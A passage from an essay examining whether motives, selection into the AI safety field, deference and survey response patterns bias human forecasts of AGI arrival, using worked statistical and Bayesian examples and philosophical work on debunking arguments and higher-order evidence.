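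Taylor is right that one pressure doesn't eliminate another. But whether forecasts as a whole are too early depends on which pressure is stronger, and neither she nor Alexander had measured that.

In 2019, another participant, who used deep learning only where there was good evidence that it worked, described how professionals were preparing for public opinion to turn against AI. Some made a name as sceptics, and others limited themselves to modest, well-tested applications. Six years later, the same person returned to the thread to say "I was way too bearish" about AI's practical impact, and that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives. Taylor said she had underestimated progress too, but she still doubted the claim she said she had mainly objected to, that AI would improve itself to overwhelming power before 2037. Neither of them blamed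 the error on a motive, and a cautious person can underestimate a technology without having a motive to do so.

### Did social pressure lengthen the 2020 forecast?

The most detailed argument about a late bias concerns a single forecast, the 2020 "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using several comparisons with biology, including the computing capacity of the human brain and all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She then estimated how quickly developers could afford more computation and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount they needed. The forecast depended on when developers could afford the amount required.

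In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concluded that most of Cotra's model had held up well but that its date was about twenty years too late, judging by current forecasts. He attributed most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had expected better algorithms to make computation about 30% more effective each year, but later data put the figure at about 200%. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. At that rate, a millionfold increase would take about six years instead of eleven. When another analyst put the newer figures into a later version of the model, it gave 2030.

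A reader of the retrospective suggested instead that social pressure might have more or less settled the answer in advance. On this view, if Cotra had started with a higher figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. The reader meant ordinary motivated reasoning, with no intent to deceive. In 2022 Cotra had moved her median to about 2040, as opinion around her was moving the same way, and attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events. The reader found that a little suspicious, but also noted that she made the change before ChatGPT, which caused the largest shift in opinion.

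Alexander answered that the details had made him believe this less. He said Cotra had only one usable study of algorithmic progress, so she had little room to choose a convenient number. It found that the computation needed for a fixed task halved about every 16 months, a gain of roughly 70% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress, partly because researchers find it easier to improve on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks, and she acknowledged that readers might prefer to adjust the figure the other way. Her judgement therefore pushed the date later, but even the unadjusted figure was far below 200% and would still have produced a date that now looks much too late.

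The reader pointed out that Cotra's 2022 revision made about five changes that shortened her timeline, and that none was just a higher figure for algorithms. A reasonable version of the model could therefore have given an earlier date from the start. Kokotajlo's experience supports this. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, he recalled changing each number in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same model could give either 2030 or 2050, people didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo thought that working with the model had changed his intuitions, rather than the reverse, but he accepted that people in general tend to fit models to their intuitions.

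All this shows that social pressure could have affected the forecast, but not that it did, and the reader conceded that the hypothesis is "worryingly difficult to properly falsify". It would help to know which inputs Cotra tried before settling on the final ones, and what dates they gave. If she had repeatedly changed her assumptions after seeing an early date but not after a late one, that would be evidence that social pressure affected the forecast.

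Insiders' recollections are mixed. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, recalled that giving AGI a 10 to 50% chance by 2036 had felt like a big bet on fast progress, compared with what most people seemed to believe. If so, the consensus was that AGI would arrive later, which could have pulled the foundation's forecasts later, but the foundation was also willing to depart from it. A researcher whose centre the foundation funded said that a foundation staff member had refused to tell him a belief, so that grantees wouldn't adopt it.

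The foundation's next model, by Tom Davidson, moved the median ten years earlier, to 2043. It appeared two months after ChatGPT, but someone who helped build it said that its basic argument was in place by December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT. That account weighs against the idea that the foundation had waited until early dates were respectable.

### Why opposite motives need not cancel

Motives that pull a person's forecast early and motives that pull it late cancel out only if they are equally strong. Suppose Nora's need for purpose makes her date five years too early, and her fear of embarrassment in front of her old colleagues makes it one year later. Her date is then four years too early. If a professor's reputation for scepticism makes their date ten years too late, and the hope of a grant makes it two years earlier, the date is still eight years too late.

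The average of their two forecasts is two years late, which is closer to the truth than either forecast. But the average depends on whom we ask. If we surveyed three people like Nora and one professor, the average would be one year early, even though nobody's reasoning had changed.

The mix of motives also differs between communities. People who find purpose in AI tend to join groups where others feel the same, while people afraid of looking like cranks stay away. A cautious university department may attract and reward the second kind of person. Members of each group would then tend to err in the same direction, so checking a date with colleagues would do little to correct it. Some people in AI safety accept that their own community leans towards early dates, but think the rest of the world leans late by more. Even if they are right about the world, Nora spends most of her time with the community,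 so she would need to know which pressures affect her most before she could tell whether to move her own date earlier or later.

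## The view that selection explains the pattern without any motive

Nora and her colleagues may agree about dates simply because of who chooses to join their field, rather than because of any pressure on them. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it than people who expect it in 2090, so the field would attract people who forecast early dates even if none of them let a wish affect their reasoning. On this view, Nora first concluded that AGI was near, left engineering because of that, and then found that the new work gave her a sense of purpose. Someone who meets her afterwards may guess that her sense of purpose led to her early forecast, when in fact the forecast led to the sense of purpose. This possibility is called reverse causation.

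Few people would take certain jobs unless they already expected transformative AI to arrive soon. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts whether AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and safety researchers rejected the idea much more firmly than academics did. This difference is unsurprising, since anyone who accepted the idea would have had little reason to become a safety researcher.

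### What each causal order predicts

Suppose someone had recorded Nora's median before she took any interest in AI safety, and again a year after she changed jobs. The possible explanations of her early date lead us to expect different records:

| Explanation | Before | A year after joining |
|---|---|---|
| She needs the work to matter | 2050 | 2029, while outsiders who saw the same evidence still say 2050 |
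| Early forecasters join | 2029 | 2029, unless news has moved everyone |
| She adopts her colleagues' date | Any date, early or late | Close to whatever her colleagues say |
| She learns more about AI | 2050 | 2029, and outsiders who study the same material move as far |

Selection is very hard to tell apart from other explanations without a record of what people believed beforehand. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts about when computers might become capable of subjective experience. Most participants had some connection to effective altruism, AI safety or LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss both. Caviola and Saad thought this might have made the forecasts earlier, but they couldn't determine why the connection existed. People who already took digital minds seriously might have sought out these communities, the communities might have acted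 as an echo chamber, or people might have grown more concerned because they studied the subject and responded sensibly to what they found.

Even a "before" record can mislead if it starts too late. Nora may have spent two years reading AI forums and making friends there before she applied for a job, and a need for purpose could have affected her forecast during that time. A record that began on her last day in engineering would show 2029 before and after the job change, wrongly suggesting that selection explained everything.

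People's forecasts of AGI also fluctuate, and someone is most likely to change careers when her forecast is unusually early. If selection alone explained the pattern, many recruits' forecasts would therefore drift slightly later after they joined, whereas a need for purpose should keep them early or make them earlier. But recruits who come to believe AGI is forty years away may return to their old jobs, and surveys of the field will then miss them. To detect the drift, researchers would have to keep surveying people who left.

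### AI Impacts' argument about researchers

The selection argument is older than the current dispute over whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2035. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, written in about 2015 by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, concluded that AI researchers' predicted dates for AI were probably too early. "Optimistic" in the title means expecting AI soon, not expecting it to go well.

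The argument is that a person's forecast depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism and views about the history of technology. People who are hopeful about AI progress for these other reasons are more likely to enter the field, and those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are then more likely to choose the subfield of AGI. AI researchers should therefore forecast earlier arrival dates than randomly chosen people who became equally well informed, and AGI researchers should forecast earlier dates still. AI Impacts limited this argument to forecasts based on personal judgement, because an explicit procedure that others can check might avoid the problem. It thought that most AI forecasts depended on judgement.

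AI Impacts estimated the size of the selection effect from a collection of past predictions. In that collection, AGI researchers gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who in turn gave earlier dates than people outside the field. AI Impacts treated these gaps as rough upper limits on the effect, since wishful thinking could also explain part of them, and put the likely bias in the available predictions at "roughly decades".

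Expertise could also produce these gaps, a weakness in the argument that AI Impacts acknowledged. AGI researchers might give earlier dates because they know something that other researchers don't. The argument also compares researchers with informed outsiders, so it shows that researchers' dates are too early only if the outsiders' dates are about right. That may have seemed a safe assumption in 2015, but forecast dates have since become much earlier, and some that looked too early then may prove too late.

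### How much selection can do by itself

A standard formula from statistics gives the size of the effect when two traits are jointly normal, which roughly means that each follows a bell curve and that they tend to rise or fall together. Here the traits are how soon a person expects AGI and how keen she is to work on it:

E[X | selected] = m − r·s·φ(z)/p

- X is the number of years until a person's median date for AGI, and E[X | selected] is its average among people who enter the field.
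- m is the average of X in the whole population.
- s is the standard deviation of X, a measure of how widely people's dates are spread.
- r is the correlation between expecting AGI soon and being keen to enter. It is 1 if keenness depends only on the forecast and 0 if the two are unrelated.
- p is the share of the population that enters.
- z is the level of keenness needed to enter, in standard deviations above the average.
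- φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, which is e^(−z²/2)/√(2π).

Suppose that people's median forecasts average 40 years away, with a standard deviation of 20 years, and that the fifth of people keenest to enter the field do so. Then p is 0.2, z is about 0.84, φ(z) is about 0.28, and φ(z)/p is about 1.4. If entry depends on the forecast alone, the correlation is 1 and entrants' forecasts average 40 − 1 × 20 × 1.4 = 12 years away. If salary, friends and a liking for mathematics also matter, so that the correlation is 0.5, entrants' forecasts average 26 years away.

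| Correlation (r) | Entrants' average | Everyone else's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 years | 40 years |
| 0.5 | 26 years | 43.5 years |
| 1 | 12 years | 47 years |

These figures are approximate, since a bell curve this wide implies that a few people think AGI has already arrived. But nobody in the example changed their forecast, to suit a wish or for any other reason. The entrants differ from everyone else only because of who chose to enter.

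In a small field, selection can shift the average forecast a lot even if people's forecasts are only weakly related to whether they join. If only the keenest 1% enter, φ(z)/p rises to about 2.67, and a correlation of just 0.2 lowers the entrants' average to 29 years. AI safety has recruited far fewer than 1% of the people who could work in it, so even a modest correlation between expecting early dates and joining could make the field's average forecast much earlier.

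Entrants could say 12 years and everyone else 47 without anyone having reasoned badly. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, a post on LessWrong, explains that even perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions can reach different conclusions, because they happen to come across different evidence. Nora might have read ten papers that mostly pointed to an early date, while Tom read ten that mostly pointed to a late one. Both could have drawn the right conclusion from what they read, but only Nora had a reason to change careers. A journalist who interviews her colleagues, even all of them, will therefore mostly meet people whose reading also pointed to an early date, and will miss the evidence Tom read.

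Selection into a field doesn't bias the overall average if everyone is counted. In the example with a correlation of 1, the fifth of the population who enter the field say 12 years and the other four-fifths say 47, which still averages 40. AI Impacts pointed out that bias arises when some groups make more predictions than others, and found that 80% of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers. If entrants supplied 80% of the answers in the example, the average would be 19 years instead of 40.

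### Who answers and who speaks up

A survey can select for early dates a second time, because people decide whether to answer it. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and 170 responded. The response rate was 65% among people who had attended two conferences on AGI and its effects, compared with 29% among the most cited AI researchers and 10% among members of a Greek professional association. The conference-goers made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who responded, and their median date was the earliest of any group. Their high response rate may reflect acquaintance more than enthusiasm, since Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised those conferences and the participants knew who was asking.

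Müller and Bostrom worried that people who found the idea confused would not reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". So they picked 28 nonrespondents at random, 11 from a conference on the philosophy of AI and 17 from the list of most cited researchers, and pressed them by personal email to answer.

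Three of the 28 non-respondents who were contacted again replied. The two highly cited researchers gave dates earlier than their group's average, by 25 years if we compare medians. The third person, from the philosophy conference, gave a date later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, though they warned that the sample was too small for confidence. The sample also represents people like Dreyfus poorly, because the 25 who still didn't answer probably included those with the strongest objections to the question.

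Low response rates are common in this kind of research. Field emailed 1,090 people, received 111 responses, and noted that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to take part. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship that also funded the survey. Steinert and Ruggeri (2020), who studied expert surveys more generally, found that people whose research was closest to the subject were the most likely to respond, while highly cited scholars were less likely to. This is reassuring if closeness brings knowledge, but the people closest to the subject of AI timelines may also be those who chose it because they expected AGI soon.

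Selection can affect even a large survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and carefully measured whether some groups were more likely to participate than others. Such checks can show, for example, that junior researchers replied more often than senior ones, but they can't directly show whether people who forecast early dates replied more often, because nobody knows what dates those who didn't reply would have given.

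Another selection effect applies to forecasts that people volunteer. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the twenty-first century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it because it is part of how they imagine that year, and those who expect it later will have no reason to. A reader who collects the predictions will therefore find only the five early ones. With each prediction set at the middle of its decade, those five average 2025, while all ten average 2050.

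### Borrowed dates

Once people have joined a community, they can come to share a date without wishing for it or seeing new evidence. Nora may think that a colleague has studied timelines more carefully than she has, and adopt the colleague's median. Such deference is often sensible. It differs from conforming for fear of losing friends, because Nora would give the same answer in private. But it becomes misleading when people count borrowed opinions as independent.

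In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) thought that many people in effective altruism could state a timeline but few had worked one out for themselves, and that all of the community's beliefs about timelines might come from the same ten or so people. If so, members would hear the same view repeatedly and become too confident in it.

Suppose Nora starts with even odds that AGI will arrive within ten years, and each independent opinion in favour should double her odds. If ten colleagues agree and each reached that view separately, her odds should rise to 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all ten took their view from one person, her odds should rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%.

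A reader of Clarke's post described a real case from 2018. More than a dozen people had told the reader that AI would soon reach a certain level of ability. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. The reader then spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis was right, and AI reached that level about a year later. But the agreement of a dozen people had added little to Hassabis's own opinion.

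Clarke also surveyed forum users about whose views they relied on, and 91 answered. *Deference on AI timelines* reports that respondents most often named themselves and Cotra, author of the "biological anchors" report, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano came next. Some of these people relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so their views weren't fully independent either. But the list was more varied than at least one reader had expected, and many respondents said they relied on their own judgement.

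The survey's respondents may have overstated their independence. Readers suggested that people like to say they have a view of their own, even in an anonymous survey. Another reader argued that people can defer without noticing. For example, suppose someone tells Nora that AGI is ten years away and gives three technical reasons. She thinks the reasons convinced her, when she was mainly trusting the speaker. She may also never hear the counterarguments, because the speaker didn't know them or left them out.

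Deference doesn't always make forecasts earlier. In a discussion of Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, one forecaster mentioned mostly leaving other people's opinions out of their probabilities, to avoid a cascade of deference. Including those opinions would have made the forecaster's median slightly later, but would also have raised the chance of a very early arrival. But in a community that already attracts early forecasters, deference can make the effect of selection harder to see. If the entrants in the earlier example averaged 26 years but disagreed widely, an outsider could tell that the question was open. If they deferred to one another until they all settled on 26, they would appear to have reached a consensus. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI companies and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, which can lead their members to make the same errors.

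### Why selection needs a different remedy

If a need for purpose has shifted Nora's forecast, she has to change how she weighs evidence. But if selection explains why her field's dates are early, even an honest look at her own reasoning will turn up nothing to fix, and whoever combines the forecasts has to make the correction. They can include people outside the field, weight each group by its size, and keep surveying people who have left. To correct for deference, they would ask each forecaster where their date came from and count ten copies of one opinion as one.

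These corrections do little to fix the forecast of someone who really is biased. Suppose entrants' forecasts average 26 years because of selection, and a need for purpose then shortens them by another five, to 21. Weighting entrants and everyone else by their numbers gives an overall average of 39 years, only one year below the original 40. But each entrant's date is still five years too early, and any decision she bases on it will carry the same error.

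Weighting also depends on finding outsiders whose opinions are worth having. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* points out that the best-informed opinions tend to be the most affected by selection, and gives the philosophy of religion as an example. About 70% of philosophers who specialise in it accept or lean towards belief in God, compared with 16% of all respondents to the same survey. The specialists know the arguments better, but many may have chosen the subject because they already believed. Similarly, few people who expect AGI in 2090 will spend years studying when it will arrive. To get round this, researchers could use AI Impacts' own standard of comparison, which is random people who became well informed. They could choose engineers at random, pay them to study the evidence for several months, and compare their dates with those of people like Nora.

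## The view that motives say little about whether a forecast is true

Even if researchers showed that a need for meaning had shaped Nora's forecast, AGI might still arrive in 2029. The evidence about computing power, algorithms and benchmark results doesn't depend on how she feels about her career. People who hold this view think that anyone who wants to know when AGI will arrive should study AI, and that arguments about forecasters' motives are mostly a distraction.

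### Explaining a belief without refuting it

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for accepting or rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, mocked a common version, which he called "Bulverism", in a 1941 essay. His invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, hears his father argue at home, when Bulver is five, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver realises that he need never refute anyone, because he can assume that his opponents are wrong and explain how they came to be so silly.

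Lewis compared judging a belief to checking a bank balance. If a man believes he has a lot of money in the bank, a critic may suspect wishful thinking, but the only way to find out is to go through the accounts. The man's wishes matter only if the sums are wrong, because they may then help to explain the mistake. Lewis therefore allowed people to discuss motives, but only after someone had found the error. Taylor followed roughly this order, judging the technical arguments before she turned to incentives.

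Someone who says "Nora only believes in 2029 because it gives her life meaning" commits the fallacy if they conclude that AGI will not arrive by then. But they may mean only that Nora should be less confident, or that other people should rely on her less. Either claim could be true even if AGI does arrive in 2029. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, meaning an attempt to weaken a belief by explaining its origin.

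### When the source of a belief should weaken it

Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers its name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and justifies it. If Nora expects transformative AI in 2029 because she read a careful study, pointing this out does not debunk her forecast.

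The worrying causes are those that have influenced a person's belief but have no bearing on whether it is true. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls these irrelevant influences. Nora's wish for her work to matter has no bearing on when AGI will arrive, but it may not have influenced her forecast either, since on the selection view her forecast came first.

Vavova's main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard in 1961, largely because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that depend on the world. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that he might have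 rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people in Cohen's position need not worry, because if their evidence is good, they can count themselves lucky that their upbringing led them to appreciate it. Vavova replies that this would let people ignore even the most damning signs of error. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it, even though the hypnosis is not evidence about Maine.

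To work out when such doubt is appropriate, Vavova imagines an experiment in which people watch a short video and then read data suggesting that pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. You find the data convincing and buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that half the participants saw hidden cues in the video that made them find the data convincing. They can't tell you which half you were in. You can't conclude from your confidence in pet therapy that you were in the half that didn't see the cues, because the cues would have produced the same confidence.

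The experimenter could also have been exposed to hidden cues at some point, but she has no particular reason to think so, whereas you have a 50% chance of having been exposed. Vavova's condition for doubt follows from this difference. People should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason to think they are mistaken. That reason must be independent of the belief and of the arguments for it, and the mere possibility of error is not enough.

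Nora therefore can't defend herself by pointing to the trend line that convinced her, since a wish may have affected her choice of it. She has to set it aside and ask how likely someone in her position would be to get the date wrong. If she knew that half of all career-changers moved their dates much earlier for no good reason, her situation would be much the same as that of the person with the puppy. But she knows only that she has a motive and that motives sometimes distort reasoning. This gives her more reason for doubt than the experimenter has, but how much more depends on how often such motives distort forecasts.

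McKenna's *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief* discusses psychological research suggesting that people's cultural background drives their attitudes to politically contentious science, such as global warming. If cultural background also drives beliefs about AI timelines, Nora has some independent reason to doubt her forecast, but she would first need to know whether findings about political disputes apply to her.

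As Vavova describes White's view, discovering an irrelevant influence weakens a belief only because it reveals some other problem, such as disagreement. On this account, Nora should be troubled that other people who know as much as she does, but don't share her motive, say 2050. Her need for purpose is not itself a reason for doubt. Vavova objects that the worry can remain when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone, their agreement would not be reassuring. Similarly, if everyone who studied timelines found their purpose in AI, their agreement on 2029 would do little to show that they had judged the evidence well.

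White also warned against asking people for independent proof that their reasoning is reliable. Nobody can check all their beliefs without relying on some of them, so this demand would leave us unable to believe anything. Vavova agrees, so her condition requires positive evidence of error. Nora therefore doesn't have to prove that she is free of bias before holding a view about AGI.

Nora might also say that the evidence about AGI is so unclear that 2029 and 2050 are both reasonable forecasts. Many philosophers accept that the same evidence can sometimes support more than one rational conclusion. But Vavova points out that people can still violate their own standards of reasoning, as Nora does if she judges studies with late dates more strictly than studies with early ones.

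### Doubting your own judgement

The argument in Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) applies when a person has evidence that her own thinking has gone wrong. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence because it concerns how well someone has judged the other evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, also titled *Higher-Order Evidence*, includes bias and fatigue among the everyday sources of such evidence. In one of Christensen's examples, a junior doctor prescribes a treatment and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. He should become less confident in the prescription and check it again, although his lack of sleep has nothing to do with the patient's illness.

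In another example, experimenters put a drug in your coffee and then give you an easy logic puzzle, which says that all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not fierce. You confidently answer that Ferdinand is not a bull. You then learn that the drug makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, though they feel normal and are often extremely confident. Christensen thinks you should now be much less sure of your answer, even if you are one of the 20% whom the drug doesn't affect, which means setting aside a good proof, at least partly.

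Christensen accepts that there is something regrettable about this conclusion. Of the philosophers he has talked to about the case, some think your confidence should fall to 20% or lower, some think you should stay fully confident, and others choose something in between.

If Kunda is right about the "illusion of objectivity", Nora, like the person in the drug case, can't rule out motivated reasoning just because she feels objective. But nobody has told her that 80% of people with her motive get their dates wrong. In another of Christensen's examples, a person learns that his weather forecasts have been systematically too optimistic, so he lowers his estimate of the chance of sun. Evidence like his would be better than what Nora has. If a few hundred of her past forecasts about AI had averaged ten points too high, she could lower her next one by about ten points.

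Without a record like that, Nora may have reason to change her forecast but no idea how. Vavova says people generally can't correct for an influence unless they know how it has affected them. If Nora can't tell whether her need for purpose or her fear of looking foolish has had more effect, spreading her probabilities over a wider range of dates would make more sense than moving her median.

Schoenfield (2022) is skeptical that there is any general way to decide when to give in to such doubts. People who set a belief aside and consider what they would think without it sometimes abandon the belief and sometimes keep it. She argues that reasoning aimed at the truth can't settle which they should do. If she is right, Nora could understand both the case for 2029 and the case for distrusting herself, and still have no further argument for following one over the other.

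### Readers who can check the argument

In the drug case, a friend who drank ordinary coffee can solve the puzzle herself. Christensen says the drug greatly affects what you should believe about Ferdinand but does not affect what she should believe, even though she also knows you took it. Evidence that someone's judgement is faulty matters to that person and to people who have to rely on them, but much less to people who can check their work.

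Tom can check a good deal of Nora's work. She has given him a spreadsheet that extends a trend in the length of tasks AI can finish. He can look up the data, correct the formulas and see how the result changes under different assumptions. Any mistake he finds is a mistake whether or not Nora's need for purpose caused it, and that need doesn't make a sound calculation less sound.

But a timeline is harder to check than a bank balance. Tom can see that Nora assumed a doubling every four months, but he may not know that she looked at five trends and kept the one that gave the earliest date. Her spreadsheet can be one-sided even if it has no errors. Her motive therefore gives Tom a reason to look for evidence she left out, especially for later dates. Once he has found and weighed that evidence, her motive is of little further use to him. He should also ask someone else to check his conclusion,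 because he has a stake in his engineering skills staying valuable.

Nora's father, who has never worked with computers, can't do any of this. He has to decide how much to rely on what his daughter tells him, and her motive matters a lot to that decision.

### How much a biased forecaster's word is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. In its odds form, it is:

odds after hearing the forecast = odds before × likelihood ratio

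The likelihood ratio is how often the forecaster would make this forecast if it were true, divided by how often she would make it if it were false. Suppose "soon" means AGI arrives within ten years, and "late" means it doesn't. Nora's father starts with odds of 1 to 3 for "soon", a probability of 25%.

He first hears "soon" from a neutral forecaster, who says it in 80% of the cases where it is true and 20% of the cases where it is false. The ratio is 80/20, or 4, so the odds rise from 1:3 to 4:3, which is a probability of 4/7, or about 57%.

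Now suppose he hears it from an invested forecaster like Nora instead. She says "soon" in 95% of cases where it is true and 60% of cases where it is false. The ratio is 95/60, or about 1.58, so the odds become 1.58 to 3 and the probability is about 35%. He learns less from her forecast because she would probably have said "soon" even if it were false.

But if she says "late", he should give her forecast more weight than the neutral forecaster's. The neutral forecaster says "late" 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, a ratio of 4 to 1. Nora says it 40% of the time when it is true and only 5% of the time when it is false, a ratio of 8 to 1.

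| Who speaks | What they say | Strength of the evidence | Chance of "soon" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral forecaster | "Soon" | 4 to 1 for soon | 57% |
| Invested forecaster | "Soon" | 1.58 to 1 for soon | 35% |
| Neutral forecaster | "Late" | 4 to 1 for late | 8% |
| Invested forecaster | "Late" | 8 to 1 for late | 4% |

The same reasoning applies to a professor whose reputation depends on AGI being far away. If his bias is equal and opposite to Nora's, he says "soon" in 40% of the cases where it is true and 5% where it is false. Hearing "soon" from him would raise the father's probability from 25% to about 73%.

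Even with her motive, Nora's saying "soon" should raise her father's probability of an early date. If he had taken her for a neutral forecaster and then learned about her motive, he should lower his probability from 57% to 35%, but not below his starting point of 25%. Going below 25% would make sense only if she were more likely to say "soon" when it was false than when it was true, and her wish for an early date gives no reason to think that. Anyone who treats her motive as evidence against an early date is making Bulver's mistake.

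The result depends heavily on how often Nora says "soon" when it is false. If the figure were 30% instead of 60%, her word would raise the probability to 51%, almost as much as the neutral forecaster's. If it were 90%, the probability would rise only to 26%. Her father can't tell which figure is right just from knowing that she has a motive. The result also depends on how regular her bias is. If she always gave a date exactly five years too early, he could add five years and learn as much from her as from someone with no bias.

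### Explanations that fit anyone

People on internet forums often object that any belief about AI could be explained by a motive. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made this objection to the idea that motivated reasoning explained why AI experts were more worried than superforecasters in a survey about existential risk. The commenter called the explanation "so easy to vary", meaning that it would seem to work just as well with different details. AI developers might exaggerate the danger to seem important, or play it down to protect their profits and status. The same argument could also be made about nuclear war or climate change. The commenter thought that motivated reasoning might play some part, but wanted further evidence.

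A longer exchange on the same forum began with an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to speed up AI. The essay criticised Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares's case for expecting advanced AI to be catastrophic. One reader suspected motivated reasoning because the founders stood to make a lot of money from AI. Another replied that the same logic applied to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. This commenter said that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money would probably stop if they announced that the risk was very low.

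Others thought the comparison unfair. They said Yudkowsky and Soares could earn as much elsewhere, whereas a founder of Mechanize might become a billionaire. Yudkowsky said he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel freer to change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's public mission sharply twice. The first time was in 2001, when he told its main funder, who had been paying for rapid progress towards AI, that safety might need work too.

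One of Mechanize's founders replied that he had argued against AI risk in hundreds of comments and conversations before he had any plan to start the company. If so, the prospect of profiting from it can't have produced his original opinion. But a reader pointed out that this was mainly a defence against the charge of lying. People may give up a lot to keep a consistent picture of themselves, so a motive other than money could have influenced him all along. Similarly, Yudkowsky's savings might mean he doesn't need a salary, but he could still be influenced by how much he cares about his life's work.

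The argument was about how dangerous AI is rather than when it will arrive, and it did little to settle even the question of danger. The commenter who had brought up MIRI's salaries regretted that so many comments had discussed money and only one had dealt with the substance of the essay. Lewis had also complained that talk of motives distracts people from the question of who is right.

Another forum user, who had spent years researching cognitive bias, was reluctant to drop the subject because motivated reasoning seemed common, powerful and largely unrecognised. They agreed that accusing only one side could polarise the debate, and suggested always mentioning the other side's motives too. That is fairer, but it doesn't make the explanation any harder to vary. If Nora's motives explain a forecast that was too early and the professor's explain one that was too late, someone could still find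 a motive for any mistake after it happened.

The better reply is to say in advance who will err and in which direction. "Nora believes in 2029 because she needs meaning" is compatible with almost anything. A more useful claim would be that people whose sense of purpose depends on AI will predict dates that are too early for it to pass particular tests, and that their dates will be further off than those of equally knowledgeable people with less at stake. If both groups are equally accurate, or the invested group's dates are too late, the claim is wrong, and proposing a different motive doesn't change that.

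Researchers could also ask both groups about something unrelated, such as how quickly solar power will spread. If Nora expects every technology to arrive sooner than it does, her stake in AI probably isn't why her AI forecast is too early. A test like this answers the complaint that the same story about motives would fit climate change or nuclear war. The story might be true of one group of experts and false of another, so each version would need its own test.

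Such tests would also give Nora's father the figures he needs. Researchers could count how often invested forecasters had said "soon" about events that didn't happen in time, and he could use that rate instead of the invented 60%. The rate would come from near-term milestones, so he would have to assume that Nora is about as biased about AGI as she is about those milestones.

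## Do wishes and identities change the probabilities people give?

Motives can pull forecasts early or late only if a wish can change the probability someone gives. The selection view doesn't require this effect. Testing for it in Nora would be hard because her wishes and beliefs developed together, but psychologists have tested for it in students, voters and industry experts for decades.

Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed experiments on desirability bias and called the support for it "surprisingly thin". They found Kunda's wider evidence for motivated reasoning compelling, but thought predictions might be a special case because people know that events may soon show whether they were right. Someone who predicts the next card from a deck may learn within a minute that she was wrong, but a student who decides she is an extravert doesn't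 have to worry about that. People making predictions may also avoid expecting what they want, to limit their disappointment.

People who forecast AI timelines face little prospect of being proved wrong. Nothing that happens by 2029 can refute Nora's 50%, and a professor who says 2070 may not live to see it. If Krizan and Windschitl are right that people think less wishfully when they expect their forecasts to be checked, forecasts of AGI should show more wishful thinking than forecasts of next year's benchmark results.

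### Why liking and expecting go together

People usually expect the outcome they want. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted he would win, while 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted Hoover would. Krizan and Windschitl cite this survey and later national ones, in which the correlation between how people meant to vote and whom they expected to win ranged from 0.42 to 0.68. A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and 1 means they rise together perfectly. Researchers have found the same link among football fans and professional investment managers.

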